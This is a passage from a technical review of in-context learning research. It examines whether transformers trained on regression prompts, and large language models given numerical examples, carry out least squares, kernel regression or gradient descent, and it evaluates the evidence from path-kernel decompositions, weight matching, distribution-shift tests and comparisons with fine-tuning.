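Domingos then rewrites the integral as a_i K(x, x_i), where K(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt is the path kernel and a_i is the average of −ℓ_i along the path, weighted by the tangent kernel. The result resembles a kernel machine, except that a kernel machine predicts with a fixed coefficient for each training example, while the weighting here makes a_i depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges. If the coefficients may vary with the new input, almost any function can be written this way. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to keep the integral form, and point out that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine.

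Domingos also argues that the result casts doubt on the view that deep learning discovers new representations, because gradient descent merely selects features from the gradients of a predefined function. That doesn't follow, since the gradients themselves change as the network learns. Consider a model of rent with two predictors, floor area and door number:

f(x) = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2.

Its tangent kernel is

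K_t(x, z) = (u_1² + v_1²)x_1z_1 + (u_2² + v_2²)x_2z_2.

Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and their true coefficients are 2 for floor area and 0 for the door number. If all four parameters start at 0.1, both predictors start with weight 0.02 in the kernel. By the end of training, the weight on floor area has risen to about 4 and the weight on the door number has fallen almost to zero. Training on the targets has shifted the kernel's weight to the predictor that matters. The similarity weights of OLS cannot adapt to the targets in this way, yet the final predictions are the same as those of OLS. Two models can therefore reach the same function with different path kernels, because the path kernel depends on the course of training as well as on the finished model.

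In extremely wide, suitably initialized networks, the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. Training on squared error then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, and the weights on the training targets do not depend on the targets' values. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) stresses that this equivalence fails for finite-width networks. It cites evidence that the best trained networks clearly outperform the corresponding fixed kernels, which suggests that changes in the kernel are an important part of what networks learn.

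### Exact formulas for real training runs

Real training takes finite steps, so the formula for infinitely small steps is only approximate. In the two-point example, two steps of size 0.1 gave a prediction of 3.6 at the input 3, while infinitely small steps over the same total time would give 3.03. Guo, He and Morel's *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the loss, which raises the prediction to 3.42. Training on random batches requires a further term for the noise from sampling examples.

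*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the approximation. Each training step moves the weights in a straight line. The method keeps the gradients for the training examples fixed at the start of that line and averages the gradient for the new input along it. The sum over all steps then equals the network's output exactly. Computing the average requires evaluating the gradient at several points along each step. With 200 points, the formula closely matched a small image classifier trained on MNIST, but using one point, as in earlier approximations, produced visible errors.

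The result is generally a separate kernel machine for every training step. Bell and colleagues show that these combine into a single one if the loss derivatives never change. This holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, if f is the log-probability of each class, because the loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class. The errors are then part of the gradients in the kernel, so the kernel still depends on the training labels. In an experiment with three clusters of points, some examples near the boundaries between classes had unusually large kernel values. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the network still misclassifying those examples late in training.

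*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact formula to AdamW, an optimiser that combines current and past gradients and also shrinks the weights at every step. The shrinkage adds a term that doesn't belong to any training example. The formula reproduced every classification made by three small networks when it used 100 points per step, but with ten points it agreed with a small transformer only 75% of the time.

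They also applied it to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 37 saved checkpoints, they simulated one update on a single batch, and the formula reproduced the resulting change in loss with an average error below 0.01% of the mean change. These tests did not trace a prediction back through the model's 4 trillion training tokens. A full decomposition would need a score for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output.

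Even an exact decomposition does not show what the model would have predicted from different data, which is what the refitting test measures. Eichin and colleagues tried to use their scores to predict the effect of training on only part of the data. The scores did about as well as an older gradient-based method and slightly worse than another, and none of the methods did well. That is not surprising, because removing an example changes every later training step, while the formula describes only the original training run.

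### Regression on learned features inside a prompt

Features learned in training can still be fixed features from the point of view of a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues show this for a feed-forward layer followed by linear attention. Suppose the feed-forward layer replaces each input x_i by m(x_i) and leaves the target alone. Attention can then take one gradient step from zero on a linear model of these features, which predicts

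ŷ* = (η/N) Σ_i m(x_i)'m(x*) y_i.

The prompt does not change the parameters of m, so the weights do not depend on the prompt's targets. The prediction is therefore linear in those targets, though nonlinear in the inputs.

Sine waves with different heights and phases make a good example, because

a sin(x + ρ) = (a cos ρ) sin x + (a sin ρ) cos x.

If a feed-forward layer supplies sin x and cos x, fitting any sine wave of the same frequency becomes a linear regression with two coefficients. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a feed-forward layer and one linear attention layer on prompts each containing ten points from a random sine wave. For comparison, they trained a feed-forward network so that a single gradient step on its last layer would fit each new curve. The two models had nearly the same loss and made very similar predictions.

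In the trained model, unlike in the construction, the feed-forward layer received the whole token, with both x_i and y_i, so an example's features could depend on its target. Changing one target in the prompt could then also change the similarity weights. This is easier to test than in ordinary training because it only requires running the model again.

Ren and Liu extend the comparison to softmax attention. They write exp(q'k) as an inner product of fixed features φ(q) and φ(k), and show that the layer's output equals the prediction of a linear model Wφ(x) after one gradient step. But the loss for this step is proportional to

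−Σ_i v_i'Wφ(k_i),

which is linear in W and has no minimum. Its gradient does not depend on the model's current predictions, so a second step would add the same update again instead of correcting the remaining error. The loss also contains the softmax's normalising sum, which differs between queries, so each query needs its own loss. The equivalence is therefore a way of rewriting softmax attention, and is not evidence that the layer fits a regression.

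With several layers, the targets can affect the features even if the first feed-forward layer ignores them. In a stack of linear attention layers that each take a gradient step, the queries and keys never use the target entries, so the prediction stays linear in the prompt's targets. A feed-forward layer between two attention layers can mix those entries with the inputs, and the next layer's keys may then depend on the targets. Layer normalisation can have the same effect because it divides by a standard deviation that may be computed partly from the target entries.

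This is why Goulet Coulombe applies the regression interpretation of a transformer only to a single attention module without softmax, taking the vectors that enter it as given. The earlier layers determine whether the module's keys represent the inputs of the prompt's examples and whether its values represent their targets.

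## What transformers trained on regression prompts have learned

With suitable weights, a transformer can approximate least squares on many prompts. To test whether training produces such weights, researchers generate artificial regression prompts, train a small transformer on them from scratch, and compare it with known methods.

### Three grades of evidence

Average errors are the weakest basis for comparison, because two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on every prompt. For example, if the correct answer is 3, predictions of 2 and 4 have the same squared error.

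A stronger test compares the predictions themselves, especially on prompts unlike those in training, where methods that all give similar answers on familiar prompts tend to fail in different ways. As shown earlier, doubling the inputs but not the targets changes the output of a linear attention layer but not the OLS prediction.

The strongest evidence that a transformer has learned a particular method is that its weights or activations match the method's steps. Researchers have found such matches mainly in very small models.

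### Errors close to those of least squares

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noiseless prompts with 20 predictors. They drew the inputs and coefficients from N(0, I) and scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero scores 1. The transformer scored 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, whereas least squares scores zero from 20 examples onwards. The transformer's typical error was about 14% of the targets' standard deviation after 20 examples and 2.4% after 40.

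A single gradient step cannot explain this accuracy. The formula derived earlier for one linear layer gives an error of 21/61, or about 0.34, after 40 examples, even with the best step size.

Memorisation cannot explain the transformer's low error on new prompts. The transformer saw 32 million coefficient vectors in training, but choosing the best of them for each new prompt would still give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 different vectors did about as well as the original, although choosing the best of those 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5.

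Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on several new kinds of prompt. With noiseless targets, least squares has an error of zero after 40 examples in every row of this table:

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Each predictor keeps the same sign in all examples | 0.004 |
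| Coefficients doubled | 0.0016 |
| Coefficients tripled | 0.028 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

Tripling the inputs raised the error about 20 times as much as tripling the coefficients did. Both changes triple the targets, so larger targets cannot explain the difference. A gradient-descent solver with fixed step sizes would show a similar pattern, because larger inputs make its steps too long, while larger coefficients only scale up its predictions. This similarity does not prove that the transformer contains such a solver.

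When the targets were noisy, the transformer's error peaked as the number of examples approached the number of predictors, as it does for unpenalised least squares. The transformer's training prompts contained no noise, so learning a ridge penalty would not have reduced its training error. This shared weakness is better evidence of a similar method than low error on prompts like those used in training. But when the predictors had very unequal variances, the transformer matched least squares only up to about ten examples, and then its error levelled off.

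### Agreement on individual predictions

Akyürek and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of several standard methods. On noiseless prompts, the scaled difference from OLS was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The differences from nearest neighbours and a single gradient step were much larger.

Short prompts are the most informative. When a prompt has fewer examples than predictors, least squares has no unique solution, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the smallest-norm solution. Garg and colleagues found the same by computing how the prediction changes with the new input, which for a linear method gives its coefficients. The resulting vector pointed almost exactly in the direction of the smallest-norm solution.

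When the coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero and the targets are noiseless, the smallest-norm solution is the best predictor, so any training procedure that works well enough will end up near it. A trained transformer's agreement with this solution shows that its predictions are nearly optimal, but not how it computes them.

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise. If the noise has variance σ² and each coefficient has variance τ², the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². At every noise level they tried, the transformer's predictions matched ridge regression most closely at this penalty.

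The penalty seems to come from the training prompts, not from an estimate of the noise in the current prompt. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on noisy prompts and tested it on noiseless ones. It still did about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both OLS and a transformer trained without noise.

The number of layers also matters. On noiseless prompts, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer transformers best matched a single gradient step, though not very closely. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS.

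These comparisons do not establish that the networks switch from one algorithm to another as they get deeper. Stopping gradient descent after a few steps, as shown earlier, acts much like a ridge penalty, so a three-layer transformer might be applying a penalty or might run out of layers before its iterations converge.

Akyürek and colleagues looked for internal evidence with probes, which are small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Their probes recovered the regression coefficients and products such as X'y from the later layers, though they called the evidence preliminary. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it or how the network computed it. A transformer that predicts accurately for any new input must represent something equivalent to the coefficients, whichever method it uses.

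### Matching the weights

The strongest evidence about what these models compute internally is for a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on prompts with ten examples and ten predictors, each predictor uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. They compared it with one step of gradient descent starting from zero coefficients, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 prompts. The two had the same loss and nearly identical predictions and implied coefficients.

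They then compared the trained weights with the hand-built ones. Multiplying the value weights by a constant and dividing the query-key weights by the same constant does not change the layer's output, so they first corrected for this difference in scale. The two sets of weights then matched closely, and a layer that used their average had the same loss as each of them.

The trained layer and the gradient step also had the same increase in error when von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs or scaled up the coefficients.

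This result passes all three tests, but a linear attention layer can compute only a narrow class of functions. Theorems described earlier show that one gradient step is the best of these for such prompts.

The match becomes weaker as the networks become more realistic:

- **Two linear layers with shared weights.** The network matched GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, in both predictions and weights.
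- **Five different linear layers.** The predictions matched GD++ after von Oswald and colleagues fitted ten constants, two per layer. But averaging the trained and hand-built weights now raised the loss, so they could not confirm a match between the weights.
- **Softmax attention and layer normalisation.** After small changes to the architecture, the network still resembled gradient descent, but less closely than the linear versions.

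All these networks received each input and its target in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched the loss of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each input began to depend strongly on the next token, which held the target. The first layer had apparently learned to join each input to its target, leaving only the second layer to do the regression. This worked only with softmax in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long.

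### Inputs from outside the training subspace

Hill and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to do regression on some kinds of input can also do it on others. They used 20 predictors and 40 noiseless examples per prompt, as in the earlier work, but drew all the training inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the transformer on inputs from that subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it, and from the full space.

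OLS works equally well in all three cases once a prompt has enough examples (10 for each subspace and 20 for the full space). The transformer did well only in the training subspace. Its error rose steadily as Hill and colleagues moved the inputs from the training subspace towards the perpendicular one. They found much the same when they restricted the coefficients instead of the inputs during training.

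Garg and colleagues had made the opposite change. They trained a transformer on inputs that spanned all 20 dimensions, and it then handled prompts from a 10-dimensional subspace easily. Apparently a transformer can still predict well when the inputs span fewer directions than in training, but not when they lie in new directions.

Even in the training subspace, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than OLS's. Hill and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier claims that transformers match OLS, but the disagreement is partly about what the error should be compared with. An error of 0.0006 is small relative to the targets but still far larger than the error of OLS, which solves noiseless problems exactly, apart from rounding. Ridge regression was also orders of magnitude worse than OLS in these tests.

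The failure outside the training subspace shows that this transformer does not run ordinary least squares (OLS), but it could still be running an iterative solver with a learned, fixed preconditioner.

The following example is an inference that Hill and colleagues did not test. Suppose there are two predictors, and the second is zero in every training prompt. A stack of gradient-step layers can learn a good step size for the first predictor, but the step size for the second never affects the training loss, so it stays near its initial value, say 0.01. If the second predictor has variance one in a long new prompt and is uncorrelated with the first, the network still runs gradient descent, but ten layers leave 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of that predictor's coefficient unrecovered.

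The same reasoning applies when the training coefficients are restricted to a subspace. As shown earlier for a single linear layer, the best fixed matrix for such prompts discards everything outside that subspace.

Hill and colleagues ruled out one simple version of this explanation, in which the transformer just runs OLS on the part of the inputs inside the training subspace. They compared the transformer with OLS on inputs from which they had removed everything outside that subspace, and its errors did not match. An iterative solver's errors might not match either, because its preconditioner could have arbitrary entries for directions outside the subspace, and these would distort the prediction.

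They also found that the last-layer activations for familiar prompts varied mainly along the same two directions. A test based on these directions accepted as familiar 94% of prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted 91% and 93%, respectively. The test could help detect prompts on which a model is likely to fail, but it gives little evidence of which algorithm the model uses.

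### Changes of scale

A fixed preconditioner cannot explain failures that occur when only the targets get larger. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless single-variable polynomials, using a separate model for each degree from one to six. The training inputs and coefficients were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The test inputs stayed in this range, but the coefficients ranged from −σ to σ.

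The table shows the results for straight lines. Larger coefficients produce larger targets, so the table gives each squared error as a fraction of 4σ²/9, the average squared error from always predicting zero.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 61% |
| Gaussian kernel, weighted average | 5% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Gaussian kernel, ridge | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
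| Polynomial kernel, ridge | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.006% | 0.005% |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naim and colleagues describe the kernel methods as degrading smoothly and the transformer as deteriorating abruptly. The kernel methods' behavior follows from the fact that, with the inputs fixed, their predictions are linear in the targets. Doubling the targets doubles each prediction and each error, so the relative error stays the same, apart from chance differences between test prompts.

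The transformer's relative error grows, so its predictions are not linear in the targets over this range. This rules out the kernel methods in the table, as well as OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent with any fixed preconditioner, because all of them are linear in the targets. Naim and colleagues tested linearity more directly by multiplying all the targets in a prompt by the same factor, and the transformer's predictions grew by less than that factor.

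The transformer could still approximate one of these methods within the range of its training data. Its relative error rises about a thousandfold between σ = 1 and σ = 2, but only to 2%, so whether the failure counts as abrupt depends on the accuracy required.

Garg and colleagues' transformer still predicted well when the coefficients were doubled, perhaps because they drew its training coefficients from a normal distribution, which occasionally produces large values. Naim and colleagues' training coefficients, by contrast, never exceeded 1.

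Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. A standard transformer applies it just before reading out the prediction, which limits the size of any prediction, so the network cannot follow a sloping line indefinitely. This limit is not the only cause, because when Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final normalisation, its relative error at σ = 10 was 81%, even higher than with it.

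They also point to attention, where the gap between the largest score and the others grows as the new input moves away from the training range, so the softmax concentrates on fewer tokens. When the new input ranged from −9 to 9, the average effective number of tokens attended to in the first layer fell to about 1.8.

This evidence is weaker. The measurement used larger inputs, not the larger coefficients in the table. Making the attention weights more even did not solve the problem, either in a finished model or during training. Models with linear attention also failed, so concentrated attention cannot be necessary for every failure, though it may contribute to some.

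Longer training, wider training ranges and other ways of encoding the numbers did not remove the failure either. Naim and colleagues also list dividing the targets in each prompt by their own scale and undoing the division afterwards. This ought to work for a change in coefficients, because prompts with large and small coefficients then give the model targets of similar size. The failures that remained may therefore have involved changes to the inputs.

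*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness with several predictors. Multiplying the coefficients, and so the targets, by 10 made a 12-layer transformer's squared error about 100 million times as large. The squared error of a method linear in the targets would have grown by a factor of 100.

### The limits of precision

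Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have judged transformers by a statistical standard and should also apply a numerical one. Statisticians usually have noisy data and do not need the tenth decimal place, but engineers who simulate fluids may need it because small errors can build up over many steps. An iterative algorithm such as gradient descent can reach this precision by running for longer.

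Liu and colleagues found that adding layers to a transformer eventually stopped making it more precise, although precision should have kept improving if each layer performed one iteration. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless prompts with 20 examples and five predictors. At first, the error fell faster per layer than it did per step of gradient descent, as earlier studies had found. But doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers barely changed the squared error, which levelled off at about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier paper from the same group (Liu, Grogan and colleagues), had reported a plateau at 10⁻⁵.

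A squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, which would be negligible in most statistical work. The plateau counts against the claim that each layer carries out an exact step of a standard algorithm, but it is compatible with layers carrying out approximate steps.

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs to form products such as x_i y_i. They trained small transformers on separate tasks. Two-layer models learned to copy numbers and apply linear transformations with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer models reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. The researchers also proved that a single softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly. If a transformer approximates multiplication only over the range of numbers it saw in training, that could also help explain why larger targets cause such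 large errors.

Linear attention multiplies exactly, but ordinary training did not find precise weights. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the task, training three-layer models to reproduce a single step of gradient descent, and reduced the random variation in the training updates. When they applied the trained models repeatedly, the squared error fell to about 10⁻¹³. They also trained models to perform up to four steps at once, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

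These models learned gradient descent because their training targets were gradient descent steps. The experiment shows that optimisation can find precise weights for a known algorithm, but not that a model would discover the algorithm from regression prompts alone, which Liu and colleagues say they have not achieved.

### Larger models and more varied training

One possible explanation for the failures under distribution shift is that the training prompts were too uniform. As described earlier, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that varied training does not help a single linear attention layer, because it has to use the same compromise matrix for every prompt. In their experiments, larger transformers trained on varied input distributions were more robust to changes in the inputs. This fits the account of deeper networks, whose effective similarity matrix can depend on the current prompt.

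Garg and colleagues also trained models of several sizes on problems with 10 to 50 predictors. Larger models usually had much lower errors on prompts with unequal variances, or with new inputs from a different region than the examples, even when they were only slightly better on familiar prompts. Comparing models only on familiar prompts can therefore underestimate what a larger model has learned.

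This evidence weakens the conclusion that transformers in general cannot learn a regression method that works on new kinds of prompt. It does not support the claim that they run OLS, because OLS gives exact answers on any noiseless prompt with enough independent examples, without needing training on varied prompts.

### A closed-form solution in a few training runs

Hagiwara tested whether training can produce the construction described earlier, in which layer normalisation divides by the variance V of the inputs in the prompt. The network had two layers of linear attention with two heads each. Each prompt contained 50 noisy examples with one predictor.

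Two features of the training made this solution easier to find. The training target was the OLS prediction, not the noisy outcome at the new input. The loss also included an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights, proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which pushes unneeded weights to zero and makes the network easier to interpret.

Hagiwara trained the network ten times. In the second layer, layer normalisation scales the activations by 1/s, where s is their standard deviation. If this scaling performs the division by V, 1/s should correlate strongly with 1/V across prompts. The correlation was 0.97 and 0.99 in two runs, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight.

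Hagiwara analysed in detail the run with the correlation of 0.97, which was also the most accurate, with an average squared difference from OLS of 0.000058. The least-squares prediction is ȳ + (C/V)u − (C/V)x̄, where C is the covariance of inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs, bars denote means and u is the new input. Hagiwara regressed the network's output on ȳ, (C/V)u, (C/V)x̄, six other terms and a constant. The first three terms had coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and all the other coefficients were close to zero.

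That result alone shows only that the network had learned to reproduce its training targets. Within the output, a single activation at the new input's token supplied almost all of the slope term (C/V)u, as in the hand-built network, so the trained network used the same division. Unlike in the hand-built network, that activation also contained several unneeded terms, which contributions from the other tokens cancelled.

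Other runs were nearly as accurate without clearly showing this division. One had an error of 0.000090 but a correlation of only 0.46. In an earlier experiment, which did not mask the new input from the attention sums, Hagiwara again found correlations above 0.9 in two of ten runs. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51, and Hagiwara concluded that the same small network may have another way to solve the problem.

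These runs show that training can produce a closed-form regression, at least with one predictor and OLS predictions as the training targets. Hagiwara suggests that the network's small size may favour this solution, because two layers leave little room for repeated gradient steps, and that larger networks may use gradient descent instead.

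## How far the view reaches into language models

The transformers in the experiments above saw only regression problems. A language model learns from text, and its setting differs in several ways:

- In the regression experiments, vectors hold x_i and y_i directly. In text, even one number can take several tokens. GPT-4o splits 0.1875 into "0", ".", "187" and "5", as Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) point out in *Robustness is Important*.
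- Language models use softmax attention with many heads and layers, and with feed-forward and normalisation layers in between.
- Each token can draw only on earlier tokens. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this turns the gradient-descent constructions into online gradient descent, which takes one step per example and need not reach the best fit if its step size stays constant.
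- Training rewards correct prediction of the next token. As *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes, the usual loss does not directly encode numerical distance. If the right digit is 8, a guess of 7 costs as much as a guess of 1.

### From attention to a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT-style models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task. Their prompts contain demonstrations, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a question, such as an unlabelled review.

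They first drop the softmax and the scaling factor. A head's output for a query q is then a sum over tokens that splits into two parts:

Σ_j v_j(k_j'q) + Σ_i v_i(k_i'q) = (W_0 + ΔW)q,

where j runs over the tokens of the question, i runs over the tokens of the demonstrations, and

W_0 = Σ_j v_j k_j', ΔW = Σ_i v_i k_i'.

Without demonstrations, the head would compute W_0q. Dai and colleagues therefore treat W_0 as the weights of a linear layer and ΔW as an update to them. In the dual form of gradient descent, a training step adds a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the values. By analogy, they call the values "meta-gradients".

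With softmax attention, a head's output is no longer its output without demonstrations plus a separate term for the demonstrations. If the demonstrations receive a share s of the total attention weight, the head's output is (1 − s) times its output without demonstrations, plus s times a weighted average of the demonstrations' values. The demonstrations therefore shrink the original output as well as adding to it, and s changes with the query. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their approximation.

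### When an update is a gradient step

Any sum of value-key products can be called a weight update, but it is a gradient step on the squared error only if each value is a prediction error scaled by the learning rate η, v_i = η(y_i − Wk_i). These values shrink as the fit improves.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the targets are 2 and 4, and the coefficient is already 2. Both errors are zero, so a gradient step changes nothing. Attention that uses 0.2 times the targets as values adds 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2 to the coefficient, so the prediction at input 3 rises from the correct 6 to 12.

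Von Oswald and colleagues' construction meets this requirement because its value matrix computes residuals. Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't show that GPT's value matrices compute anything similar.

More algebra cannot show that the view applies to language models, because any values can be written as a gradient step on a loss that is linear in W, such as Ren and Liu's loss for softmax attention. The same is true of squared error if W starts at zero, because each error then equals its target and we can treat the values as the targets.

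*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) unintentionally illustrates the problem by reversing the roles in Ren and Liu's account. In Ren and Liu's version, the question's tokens supply the initial weights and the demonstrations supply the gradient. In Li, Liu and Li's, the demonstrations set the initial weights and the question's tokens update them, but the sum is the same with its terms in a different order.

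*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the rewriting to the architectures of Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models. It shows that the effect of a context can be written exactly as a change in the model's weights, and it expresses that change as gradient steps on a constructed loss. But the change depends on the current token, so it has to be recomputed for each token, whereas least squares produces one list of coefficients for all new inputs.

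There is some behavioural evidence that errors matter. After reading "The girl gave the boy the ball", people are more likely to use the same sentence structure again, and the effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb. Error-driven learning predicts this because a less expected example produces a larger error and so a larger update, as *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found the same pattern in language models.

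However, simple counting predicts the same effect. If a structure has appeared in a fraction m of n cases, one more appearance raises the fraction by (1 − m)/(n + 1), which is larger when m is small. A rival account treats in-context learning as this kind of belief updating. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a belief-updating model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave on held-out data.

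### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also offered experimental evidence. They gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 demonstrations for each of six text classification tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models' key and value matrices on the same demonstrations in the same order, taking one step per example.

In-context learning gave the right answer on 86% of the examples that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger model. These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because any two methods that improve a model tend to fix its easier mistakes. On one sentiment task, the smaller model with demonstrations was right on 92% of the examples that fine-tuning had corrected, but it was also right on 93% of all examples. Averaged over the six tasks, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 9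 percentage points, compared with 20 for demonstrations.

The average cosine similarity between the two methods' changes to the attention outputs was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, so the changes were still mostly in different directions.

As further support, the researchers added a momentum term to attention, modelled on a common improvement to gradient descent. This raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term only adds a decaying sum of recent values, and they note that favouring recent tokens was already known to help language models.

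Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes. Let z be the original output, and let r and r* be two unrelated changes, perpendicular to z and to each other, each √3 times as long as z. Both new outputs are twice as long as z, and after scaling the first change becomes

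(z + r)/(2‖z‖) − z/‖z‖ = (r − z)/(2‖z‖).

The second becomes (r* − z)/(2‖z‖). Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4 even though r and r* are unrelated. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then ran the same comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. The averages over five tasks are:

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
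|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity in attention outputs therefore cannot be evidence of a learned algorithm. The attention scores do favour the trained model on average, but not on every task.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural mismatch between a forward pass, where each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, and fine-tuning, where a layer's gradient also depends on later layers. When they gave every layer its own prediction loss, so that no layer needed information from later ones, the average similarity over six tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the scores. They could not rule out that side effects of this method, such as its larger updates, contributed to the increase.

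Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that we can learn little about models trained on ordinary text from showing that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, or that it learns to when trained on regression prompts. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction, scaled up to LLaMA-7B, would make over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This difference in sparsity is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

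Shen and colleagues' argument about order is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result for examples in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Deutch and colleagues reply that taking one step per example removes the contradiction. In the earlier two-point example (inputs 1 and 2, targets 2 and 3), online steps of size 0.2 from zero give a coefficient of 1.28 in one order and 1.36 in the other, while a single batch step gives 1.6 in both. However, Shen and colleagues had already tested two such variants on LLaMA-7B and found in-context learning much more sensitive to order than either variant.

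They also compared the model's ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning on up to eight demonstrations. The predictions agreed more between two orderings of the same demonstrations in the prompt than between in-context learning and fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes over these few examples, which invites overfitting, and even a model that implicitly took a few gradient steps would not match the result. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

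Much of this dispute comes from two uses of "gradient descent". Dai and colleagues mean updates to the transformer itself, whereas von Oswald and colleagues mean updates to a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Deutch and colleagues found evidence against the first kind of update but did not test for the second in language models.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a trained linear attention layer closely matched one step of gradient descent. When they added nonlinear layers and used real regression data, the match stayed close for bicycle rentals, whose features are bounded, but weakened for California house prices, whose features include extreme values. They state that they do not claim large language models perform gradient descent.

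### Regression examples in a prompt

A more direct test is to put numerical examples into a language model's prompt and ask for the next target. According to *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Vacareanu and others reported in 2024 that language models given such examples could match or outperform traditional regression methods on various tasks.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on random functions of one to four inputs. The functions were drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and the models received up to 49 noisy examples of each. Their errors were well below those of copying the nearest example's target, and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression. Gaussian-process regression uses the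 kernel ridge formula given earlier, with the noise variance as the penalty, so its prediction is also a weighted sum of the targets.

They then asked which kernel made the models' answers most probable, and a kernel for rough functions did best. But when they applied the same test to a Gaussian process that used a smooth kernel, the test again picked the rough kernel, even though the correct one was among the candidates. Rough kernels give wider predictive distributions, which assign more probability to answers far from the predicted mean.

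With more predictors, language models have done much worse. Liu and colleagues used ten predictors and a linear target with a little noise. With normally distributed inputs, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had an average absolute error of 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with 500. Always predicting the mean gave 1.53. With 500 examples, least squares would get close to 0.08, the error from the noise alone.

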